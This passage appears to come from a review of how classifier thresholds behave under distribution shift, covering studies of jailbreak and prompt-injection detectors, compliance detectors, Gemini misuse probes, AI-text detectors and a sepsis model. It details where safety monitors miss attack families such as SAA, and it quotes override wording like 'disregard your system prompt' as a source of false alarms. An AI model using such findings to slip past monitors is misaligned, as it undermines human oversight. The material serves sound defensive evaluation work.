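In ordinary cross-validation, a classifier can benefit from recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time from the same activations. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising any of these is enough to determine the label. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the datasets that contain both classes.

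The effect of a fixed threshold varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, recall on the all-malicious datasets ranged from 43% to 99%, and the false-positive rate on the all-benign ones ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%. On datasets with both classes, the threshold that gave the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

A dataset with only one class cannot test a joint target for precision and recall. If every prompt is malicious, precision is 1 at any threshold that flags something. Precision is 0 whenever the classifier flags anything in an all-benign dataset, and recall is undefined. Combining recall from one dataset with the false-positive rate from another would give a number that looks like precision, but the two rates would come from separately trained classifiers, and the prevalence would be arbitrary.

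The six mixed datasets allow a proper test, though their prevalence ranges from 30% to 95%, which affects the best threshold. For BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the best threshold was 0.01, and using 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points. Flagging every BIPIA prompt gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, which meets a joint target of 0.9 even though the classifier's AUROC there was 0.655, the lowest of the six. The low threshold may therefore reflect little more than the high share of malicious prompts.

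Prevalence is a weaker explanation for deepset, a small dataset in which 37% of prompts are malicious. Its best threshold was also 0.01, and using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 8 points. The classifier seems to have given many of deepset's malicious prompts very low scores. On another dataset, safeguard, AUROC was 0.994 and using the default threshold lowered F1 by less than a point.

Fomin also looked for one threshold for all the held-out predictions together. The best was 0.01, with an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5. Because the best F1 was below 0.85, no common threshold could have reached 0.85 on both precision and recall with this mix of prompts. This is weaker evidence about any single dataset, since the datasets may have different score scales.

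### A false-positive limit set on the wrong prompts

Operators of security tools often fix a limit on false positives, because benign inputs vastly outnumber attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a limit holds up for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse to give. The study tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, and a simpler one that uses only how predictable the text is, on four language models and twelve families of published attacks.

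The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false positives on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts, depending on the language model. Of the other four detectors, three exceeded 5% on all four models and one exceeded it on three models. On WildChat, a second set of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

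A threshold set on 200 prompts will miss its nominal rate somewhat by chance. The researchers calculated that, if Dolly and ToxicChat had the same distribution, the measured rate would be below about 9% with 95% probability. All four MTK results are above that. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave fewer false positives than those set on Dolly, so the small calibration set was not the main cause of the excess.

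The choice of Dolly probably made things worse for MTK in particular. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of reference examples, and some of the benign ones come from Dolly. It therefore tends to give Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly ends up too low. This resembles the error of tuning a threshold on training examples.

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using separate ToxicChat prompts. The table shows MTK's false-positive rates before and after the reset, followed by its recall at the new threshold. The last two columns cover one attack family, labeled SAA in the paper.

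| Language model | False positives, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Mean recall, 12 families | AUROC, SAA | Recall, SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 0.570 | 0.942 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 0.742 | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 0.608 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 0.554 | 0.850 | 0.026 |

Resetting the threshold brought the false positive rate back to about 5% or less but lowered recall. On Llama-2, mean recall fell from 0.965 at the Dolly threshold to 0.570. The 0.965 was high largely because the detector was flagging nearly a quarter of benign prompts.

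The study has no natural attack rate, so calculating precision requires assuming one. If 1% of prompts were attacks, spread evenly over the twelve families, precision on Llama-2 would be about 4% at the Dolly threshold and 10% at the new one, both far below any ordinary target.

Under a stricter limit of 1%, even the best internal detector, a linear probe on Llama-3, had a mean recall of only 0.416. It flagged 2 of 500 benign prompts, which would give a precision of about 0.51 if 1% of prompts were attacks. But two false positives are too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. The true rate could be as high as 1.3%, which would lower precision to about 0.25.

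### High AUROC with almost no recall

The SAA results are the most extreme. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family but caught only one attack in 500 at the recalibrated threshold. If the scores had been normally distributed with equal spread in both classes and the same AUROC, recall at that false-positive rate would have been about 0.55.

Both figures can be correct if the attacks' scores are bunched together. Suppose every attack scored higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%. AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flagged 5% of benign prompts would be above every attack's score, so recall would be zero. Lowering the threshold until it flagged just over 8% of benign prompts would raise recall to 1.

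Something close to this happened on Llama-2. Recall for SAA rose from 0.114 to 1.000 as the false-positive rate rose from 0.054 to 0.076, or from 27 to 38 false positives in a test set of 500 benign prompts. If a tenth of all prompts were SAA attacks, precision would also rise, from 0.19 to 0.59, because the lower threshold catches many more attacks with few extra false alarms. Raising the first threshold would therefore be the wrong response to too many false alarms, though an operator would be tempted to do it.

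Tehabsim and colleagues divide cases of low recall into ranking failures and operating-point failures. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't reliably score attacks above benign prompts, so AUROC is low. HiddenDetect, another of the internal detectors, had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it usually scored attacks below benign prompts. In an operating-point failure, AUROC is high but the attacks' scores fall below the threshold needed to limit false positives, as happened with MTK for SAA on the two Llama models.

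A better threshold would fix this "operating-point failure" only if the operator can relax the 5% limit. If the limit is firm, the recalibrated threshold is already about as low as it can go, and high recall for SAA on Llama-2 is unattainable despite the AUROC of 0.942. If the operator can accept 7.6%, the same detector catches every SAA prompt in the test.

The Llama-3 result rules out some precision and recall targets at every threshold. MTK caught almost none of the SAA attacks while flagging 16 of 500 benign prompts, and a higher threshold could not catch more attacks. If a tenth of prompts were SAA attacks, precision at any lower threshold could be at most 0.78 in this sample, or 0.86 after allowing for sampling error, even with perfect recall. At that prevalence, therefore, no threshold could achieve 0.9 for both precision and recall.

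Changing the detector can move the curve, sometimes at a cost. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3, recall for SAA rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while mean recall for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and for the other families from 0.472 to 0.095. (These are averages over three versions of the reference bank, so Mistral's starting figure differs from the one in the table.)

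Such gaps appeared in 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a language model. In each of the 11, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 0.20 at the 5% threshold. A detector can miss almost all attacks in one family and still have a high average recall or meet a joint target that applies only to all attacks together.

### Ranking carries over better than the threshold

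In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured how AUROC and thresholds transfer across 20 regulatory domains, including data protection, healthcare and finance. Compliance detectors judge whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The researchers built a simple detector from a language model's activations. They used the average difference in activations between compliant and violating cases as a direction, then scored new cases along it. They fitted the direction and threshold in each domain and tested them in every other, giving 380 ordered pairs of domains.

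AUROC barely changed, averaging 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and it was at least 0.79 for every pair. Thresholds transferred less well: one set for a 5% false positive rate in one domain had a median rate of 7% in another, and the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%. In about one transfer in twenty, the detector therefore flagged a quarter or more of compliant cases. Because the typical result was acceptable, an operator who checked only one or two new domains might never see the bad ones.

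Average accuracy can also hide the problem. At a threshold midway between the two classes, it fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, but accuracy in the worst cases was 0.556, close to guessing.

Sampling error accounts for some of the spread. The smallest domain had only 73 pairs of cases, and only a fifth of those were used to set the threshold, far fewer than the 59 negatives needed to certify a 5% limit. Sadhu and colleagues also examined 210 pairs of domains that are less sensitive to small samples and still found the long tail of high false-positive rates.

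The stable AUROC is less impressive than it looks, because it stayed at about 0.95 even when the researchers deleted the rule from each case or substituted one from another domain. The detector appears to respond to general signs of wrongdoing in the description rather than to the rule, which would help explain why it transfers so well between domains. Such a detector would not help if a regulator changed a rule and the descriptions stayed the same, which is a kind of concept shift.

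The ranking fell to about chance when the researchers fitted the direction on compliance data and tested it on general safety data (AUROC 0.55), or the reverse (0.48).

The same audit included several guard models, which are language models that developers have fine-tuned to flag harmful content. At their shipped thresholds these rarely flagged regulatory violations, with recall between 0.08 and 0.22. The researchers then gave each a threshold fitted to labelled compliance cases:

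| Detector | AUROC | F1, shipped threshold | F1, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 |

Qwen3Guard's poor F1 was mostly due to its threshold. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, in the last two rows, also improve greatly, but their F1 remains below 0.667, which a detector would get by flagging everything, since half the cases are violations. A new threshold makes these two flag more violations but doesn't make them useful for this task.

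### Resetting the threshold with ten labels

If the ranking is good but the threshold is wrong, a few new labels may be enough to correct the threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The researchers asked Jev whether language models' outputs showed failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or privacy violations. The study covered 44 benchmarks, and the main results come from 31 of them. Jev had no threshold tuned on source data, so the researchers started from 0.5, the natural cut-off for a probability.

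Median AUROC was 0.886, and median F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 was 0.706. Choosing a threshold with ten labelled items from the same benchmark raised median F1 to 0.793. The researchers also used cross-validation, choosing the threshold on one half of a benchmark and testing it on the other, which gave a median F1 of 0.822. Ten labels provided about three quarters of the improvement that came from fitting the threshold with many more.

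Jev's calibration looked much better on the pooled benchmarks than on individual ones. Its expected calibration error was 0.047 on the pooled predictions, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected from sampling error alone. On a single benchmark, Jev's average predicted probability of failure typically differed from the actual failure rate by 12.5 percentage points. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors partly cancelled when pooled. An operator uses a detector on one kind of data at a time, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to the calibration they will get.

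When Guo and colleagues corrected for prevalence without labels, using a standard method that estimates the new prevalence from the scores, median F1 fell to between 0.571 and 0.690. Such methods need scores that are calibrated except for the effect of the change in prevalence, and Jev's evidently were not.

The benefit of fitting a threshold was also uneven, with much of it coming from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked outputs well but gave nearly all of them low scores. The researchers separately analysed eight benchmarks with validated labels, which either follow directly from a known correct answer or come from a scorer whose agreement with people has been measured. On these, median F1 was 0.721 at the default threshold, and a threshold fitted on ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025.

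Small samples are one likely reason. On PrivaCI-Bench, a privacy benchmark with validated labels, 12% of items are positive, so ten items drawn at random would include no positives about 29% of the time. But cross-validated thresholds were fitted on far more labels and still had a median F1 of only 0.694 on the validated benchmarks. Fitting a new threshold mostly adds noise when 0.5 is already close to the best one.

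Results varied similarly by type of failure. With cross-validated thresholds, median F1 rose from 0.535 to 0.905 for prompt injection, where a model follows instructions planted in its input, and from 0.640 to 0.890 for sycophancy. It fell from 0.868 to 0.783 for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is graded, and from 0.741 to 0.697 for concealing uncertainty. These declines rest on few benchmarks, three for reward hacking and one for concealing uncertainty. For social bias, median F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.848, which is still below the 0.868 obtained by flagging every item.

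In one comparison, using the best possible threshold barely helped. Guo and colleagues measured how well Jev agreed with human judgments of whether GPT-3.5 had complied with harmful requests. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Jev's kappa was 0.668 at the default threshold and 0.688 at the best one. An existing automated scorer had the same AUROC as Jev but a kappa of 0.790, so more labels for choosing Jev's threshold would not have closed the gap.

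## An experiment that tries every threshold

Most of the experiments above measure a classifier at only one or two thresholds, which leaves open whether another would have worked. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried every threshold. Their detectors look for prompt injection, which is instructions planted in text that a language model will read. Such a detector checks text before it reaches the language model and blocks whatever it flags, so a false positive means a harmless request gets no answer.

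### The detectors and the data

Shire and Kim trained three detectors. The simplest is a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The other two are DistilBERT and DeBERTa, pretrained language models that they fine-tuned for the task. They trained each detector five times with different random seeds, though the logistic regression came out the same every time.

The main corpus has 35,000 prompts, with 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. Injections make up 53% of the test set. All paraphrases of the same original are in the same part of the corpus, so a detector cannot score well by recognising a reworded training example. All three detectors score very well on this ordinary test set. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts.

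The shifted data are 1,472 harmless prompts on topics close to prompt injection, such as security, system prompts and the behaviour of language models. The researchers wrote 600 of them to be as difficult as possible. A topic filter selected the other 872 from three public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly, regardless of whether any detector would have flagged them. One of the researchers rechecked a sample of 200 from the whole set and found only three that were not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who could not see those labels, disagreed about one. Mislabelled injections therefore cannot explain false-positive rates of 20% or 30%.

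### The sweep

The requirement was an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and a false-positive rate of at most 0.10 on the 872 external prompts. Shire and Kim moved the threshold in steps from 0 to 1 for every detector and seed, and no detector met both targets at any step.

| Detector | F1 at the validation threshold | False-positive rate there, external prompts | Lowest rate with F1 of at least 0.95 | Range of that lowest rate over seeds |
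|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.150 to 0.311 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.123 to 0.388 |
| Logistic regression | 0.967 | 0.451 | 0.241 | Same for all seeds |

(The figures for DeBERTa and DistilBERT are averages over five seeds.)

A better threshold would cut DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the external prompts by almost a third and roughly halve the logistic regression's. But the average rates would still be more than twice the limit, and an operator could expect to do somewhat worse because these are oracle thresholds. One DistilBERT seed came close to the limit at 0.123, but nobody could have predicted from the ordinary test set which seed it would be.

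### Confident errors

DeBERTa gives very few prompts a middling score. For one seed, 62.8% of the full set of 1,472 harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore reduces the share of harmless prompts flagged by only about 5 percentage points.

The threshold with the highest F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five DeBERTa seeds. Yet F1 on the test set hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.0008, because few prompts have scores in the range where the thresholds differ. The false-positive rate on the external prompts varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.064.

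Scores this high on harmless prompts do not alone support Shire and Kim's claim that no threshold can recover those prompts. A threshold of 0.99 would clear a harmless prompt that scores 0.95, and it would miss few injections if nearly all of them scored above 0.99. The claim depends on whether harmless prompts and injections overlap at the top of the range, and the sweep is the evidence that they do.

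The sweep's step size matters for the same reason. The researchers chose their validation thresholds in steps of 0.002. A sweep with the same steps could not distinguish between scores above 0.998, where an overconfident detector may place a large share of the injections.

Vocabulary is the likely cause of the errors. In the logistic regression, words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" weigh heavily towards classifying a prompt as an injection, and words about overriding instructions appear in 23% of the external prompts. A request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.717. The two neural detectors are harder to inspect, and Shire and Kim offer the same explanation for them only as a hypothesis. It is consistent with DeBERTa flagging 59% of the external prompts that contained wording such as "act as" or "imagine you are", compared with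 25% of the rest.

The rates also differed between the three collections. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. The Dolly rate was within the limit, but it was based on only 68 prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied three quarters of the external prompts and was the only collection not used in training. With a different mix of prompts, some threshold might well have met the requirement.

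### Recalibrating and retraining

Both neural detectors are overconfident, so Shire and Kim tested whether temperature scaling would help. It roughly halved DeBERTa's expected calibration error, from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. It also adds no new operating points, so this check confirms the algebra but is not separate evidence about the detectors.

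Retraining can change how a detector ranks prompts, so it is a more serious test. The researchers added 419 harmless prompts with security-like wording to the training data. The table gives false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 before and after retraining, averaged over the seeds.

| Detector | Prompts the researchers wrote | External prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.481 before, 0.001 after | 0.314 before, 0.310 after |
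| DistilBERT | 0.484 before, 0.012 after | 0.461 before, 0.390 after |

The extra training almost eliminated false positives on the researchers' own prompts, which closely resemble the added examples. On the external prompts, it made no difference for DeBERTa, and the drop for DistilBERT could be due to chance because there were only five seeds. Testing only on the researchers' own prompts would therefore have made the problem look solved. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 had no clear effect.

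Shire and Kim did not try the obvious next step, which is to add training examples of the same kind as the external prompts. They also report the retrained detectors' rates only at a threshold of 0.5, so another threshold might do better than any did before retraining.

### Converting the requirement to precision

The requirement combines an F1 score, measured on a test set in which about half the prompts are injections, with a false-positive rate measured on a set with no injections. Because the two measurements come from different data, the requirement is not a joint target in the sense used so far. Converting it into one requires assuming that injections in the new traffic score as they did in the ordinary test set, and that all the harmless traffic resembles the 872 external prompts.

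An F1 of 0.95 implies a recall of at least 0.90. The table shows the highest possible precision at each of three false-positive rates, which is reached when recall is 1.

| Injections as a share of traffic | Rate of 0.10 (the limit) | Rate of 0.123 (best single seed) | Rate of 0.226 (DeBERTa's average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

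When half the traffic is injections, the requirement is close to a target of 0.9 for both precision and recall. No threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 reached a precision of 0.9, even for the best seed. The average DeBERTa detector could roughly meet a softer target of 0.8 precision and 0.9 recall, since a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.226 give a precision of 0.80.

The requirement is too lenient to be much use when injections are rarer. A detector that fully met it could still have a precision of only about a half when injections make up 10% of traffic, and under a tenth when they make up 1%.

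In practice, security-like prompts will make up only a part of harmless traffic, and the set says nothing about how large a part. Shire and Kim are clear that the set measures sensitivity to a certain kind of input and does not predict the error rate in use. They also calculated precision at the validation thresholds for different shares of harmless inputs:

| Harmless share of traffic | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
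|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 99.9% | 0.070 | 0.038 |

This fall in precision comes entirely from injections becoming rarer, not from difficult prompts, because DeBERTa's figures correspond to a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, its rate on ordinary harmless prompts. Difficult prompts would lower precision further. If 5% of the harmless traffic resembled the external prompts, DeBERTa's precision at a 90% harmless share would drop from 0.89 to about 0.79.

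A higher threshold would raise these precisions, but the ordinary test set is too small to show how far. When 99.9% of prompts are harmless, a precision of 0.9 requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0001. The test set has 1,848 harmless prompts, so even one false positive gives a rate of 0.0005.

### Two figures that conflict

Shire and Kim also searched without the F1 floor, looking for the lowest false-positive rate on the full set of 1,472 harmless prompts at any threshold that still caught at least half of the injections. DistilBERT could get down to 0.10, and even to 0.05, with a recall of 0.789. Whether DistilBERT fails therefore depends on how much recall the operator requires. An operator who accepts catching 79% of injections could choose a threshold that keeps false positives within the limit, even on prompts selected to be difficult.

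DeBERTa's figures in this search contradict each other. The paper gives DeBERTa's lowest false-positive rate at a recall of at least 0.50 as 0.155, but reports in the same sentence that DeBERTa meets the 0.10 limit with a recall of 0.922. If it does meet that limit, its lowest rate can be at most 0.10, because a recall of 0.922 is above the 0.50 minimum. No table in the appendix resolves this. Perhaps 0.155 is an average over seeds and 0.922 comes from the best seed, but the paper does not say so.

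The conflict affects the main result. DeBERTa can catch 98.4% of injections with a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary prompts, so at a recall of 0.922 its precision on the ordinary test set should be at least about 0.99, and its F1 about 0.955. If the 0.922 figure is right, the threshold that produces it meets the F1 floor and also keeps the false-positive rate on the full set within 0.10. The paper reports that no threshold does both.

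The result for the 872 external prompts could still hold, because a rate of 0.10 on the full set allows a rate of up to 0.17 on those prompts, and DeBERTa's best seed had 0.150 there. But the margin is small. Rerunning the sweep with every distinct score as a threshold would resolve the conflict and address the concern about scores above 0.998.

### Sweeps with both classes in the new data

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, avoided the problem of two datasets by tracing ROC curves on shifted sets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Among the thresholds on such a curve that keep false positives within a required limit, the lowest has the highest recall, so comparing its recall with the required minimum shows whether any threshold meets both requirements.

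The experiment used a range of detectors trained on 694 prompts, three times with different splits of the data. On ordinary test data, the best recall at a false-positive rate of 10% was 0.98. On a shifted set of 384 harmful requests and 384 everyday instructions, the best recall at the same rate was 0.63. With equal classes, a precision of 0.9 requires a false-positive rate of at most 11%, so almost certainly no detector in the comparison could reach 0.9 on both precision and recall. A target of 0.85 for precision and 0.6 for recall was attainable, since a recall of 0.63 at a 10% false-positive rate gives a precision of 0.86.

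Another of Akinrele and Gowda's shifted sets pairs 339 injections with 339 harmless prompts full of words that injections often use. They also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, on this set. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught one of the 339 injections (0.29%), while a simple model based on word frequencies caught 54%. But on a third set, with more conventional harmless prompts, LLM Guard had the best recall at that rate of the detectors they compared.

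PIDS-Bench also tests the classifier inside ProtectAI's LLM Guard. At its default threshold, the classifier flagged only 8.3% of the 872 external prompts, which is within the limit, but its F1 on the ordinary test set was 0.904. The threshold with the best F1 on the validation data raised this to 0.929, still below the floor of 0.95, so the classifier probably fails the requirement at every threshold too. It fails because it misses too many injections, unlike the detectors that Shire and Kim trained, which flag too many harmless prompts.

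Detectors can also give very low scores to the attacks they miss. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors, including ProtectAI's, at thresholds set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark. On other data, at the same thresholds, the detectors missed from 1% to 97% of attacks, and the missed attacks had an average score of about 0.01 or less. A lower threshold could catch these attacks without many false alarms only if harmless inputs scored even lower, and results at a fixed threshold cannot show whether they did.

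### Shorter texts, and a case where the old threshold was fine

Detectors of AI-generated text show how the carried-over threshold and the best available threshold can both fail, for related reasons. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied detectors whose score is an average over a passage's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Averages over fewer tokens vary more. If a threshold gives a false-positive rate of a on passages of m tokens, and the average score of human text does not depend on length, then on passages of n tokens the rate is

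1 − Φ(z × √(n/m)),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that gives the rate a, and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For a rate of 5% at 200 tokens, z is 1.645, and the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens. The measured rate for a detector called Binoculars was 29.4%. For a detector based on log-likelihood it was only 1.0%, because human text also gets lower average scores when it is short.

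Janga and Zhan then set a separate threshold for each length, which brought the average false-positive rate back to 5% at every length, but recall remained poor. The best of three detectors caught 10.5% of AI-generated passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200 tokens. None reached a recall of 0.80 at any length tested. With equal numbers of human and AI passages, Binoculars would have a precision of about 0.90 at 200 tokens, so it would miss a target of 0.9 for both precision and recall only because its recall is too low.

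Longer passages would remedy this. Under the same normal approximation, the length needed for a given recall is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the average scores of human and AI text. Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens for a recall of 0.80, though they extrapolated this from 200-token passages.

When the recall target is extreme, even a sweep can seem to find no usable threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports threshold sweeps for models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. On a dataset called DDR, one model missed no cases only when the threshold was as low as 0.03. Specificity was then 0.10, so the model cleared about 106 of roughly 1,030 people without referable disease. The threshold had to be that low because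 a recall target of exactly 1 requires the model to flag even the lowest-scoring patient with referable disease.

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, fixed a threshold for each of several versions of an AI-text detector. They then swept the threshold on four benchmarks to measure how much balanced accuracy the fixed threshold lost compared with the best one. The loss was under one percentage point in 18 of 24 combinations of version and benchmark. The other six losses were all on a benchmark of paraphrased texts, where the average loss was 4.2 points and the worst was 13.6.

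The small losses offer limited reassurance because the training data included examples from the same benchmark collections, so the shift was mild. They also measure only how much a better threshold would gain. On the rewritten texts, one earlier version of the detector had a balanced accuracy of 84% at its fixed threshold. If it lost the average amount there, its best threshold would reach about 88%, still below the minimum of 90% needed for both precision and recall to reach 0.9 with equal classes.

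## Evidence from systems in use

People who evaluate working systems usually publish error rates only at the threshold they used or proposed. Even so, those rates are sometimes enough to show that no threshold can meet both the precision and recall targets.

### Probes for misuse of Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like Gao's activation monitors, these probes score a prompt from the language model's internal states. The work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model, but the published error rates come from test datasets, not live traffic.

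The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for the miss rate on attacks, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Attacks are rare, so the researchers wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they accepted occasional ones on security questions.

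According to the paper's summary of its datasets, the validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The rule gave one percentage point of false positives the same weight as ten points of recall. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count about 100 times as much as a false alarm.

The researchers deliberately made the validation data unlike the test data. The harmless validation prompts excluded coding, for example, while the harmless test prompts were all about coding. The test data also included very long prompts, which placed a request among whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results therefore show how a carried-over threshold performs:

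| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |
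| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 0.3% |

The attention and MultiMax probes perform similarly on short prompts but make opposite errors on long ones. The attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so it can miss a brief harmful request diluted by the code around it. The MultiMax probe takes the highest token score from each of its 20 scoring units, called heads, and adds those scores together. One harmful passage is enough to raise the total, but so are a few harmless tokens that happen to score high, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain them. That is probably why the MultiMax probe flagged most of the harmless long prompts.

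The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This keeps a short harmful passage detectable while limiting the effect of a stray token. The probe did not need long prompts in its training data. Adding them to the attention probe's training data worked about as well but increased the resources needed for training 22-fold.

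The paper does not sweep the threshold on each dataset, so the table cannot show which failures a new threshold would fix. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold might have caught many more attacks with few false alarms. The MultiMax probe missed no long attacks, so a higher threshold might have kept it from flagging many harmless prompts. By Sameni's bounds, the AUROC on long prompts could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1 for the attention probe and from 0.18 to 1 for the MultiMax probe.

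The rolling-window probe may therefore rank long prompts no better than the other probes do, and only keep its scores on the same scale at every length. If so, a separate threshold for long prompts would have been a simple alternative, since an operator always knows how long a prompt is. Setting it would take labelled long prompts but no retraining.

Kramár and colleagues did not set a joint target for precision and recall. At the rolling-window probe's threshold, precision on long prompts would be about 0.44 if 1% of them were attacks and 0.07 if 0.1% were. A precision of 0.9 at the same recall and 1% prevalence would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which is less than one false positive among the 812 harmless long prompts in the test. Even a full sweep of thresholds on these data could not confirm a rate that low.

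The number of long attacks is also uncertain. The paper lists 1,718, but the miss rates of all the classifiers trained without long prompts are consistent with a set of 231. The researchers removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, which may explain the difference. If there were 231 attacks, the attention probe missed 203 and the rolling-window probe missed seven.

Other kinds of attack remained difficult. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Raising recall on the multi-turn attacks to 0.9 would require a lower threshold, which would flag at least as many harmless conversations. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, precision would then be at most 0.897, so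 no threshold would reach 0.9 on both measures in this sample. But the reported rates for harmless conversations are all consistent with a set of just 61, which would be too few to tell whether such a narrow miss is real.

A single weighted error rate can hide failures of this size. The attention probe had a weighted error rate of 3.53% over all the test data, slightly lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to do the same job. Passing the uncertain prompts to a larger language model gave lower errors than using the selected probe alone.

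### The original Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have published much more about their sepsis alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

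*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a recall of 0.33 and a precision of 0.12. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

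No threshold could have reached even 0.3 precision and 0.5 recall on these data. Catching more than a third of the cases would have required a lower threshold, which would have kept all 6,128 false alarms. Even if it had caught all 2,552 cases and added no false alarms, precision would have been only 2,552/8,680, or 0.29.

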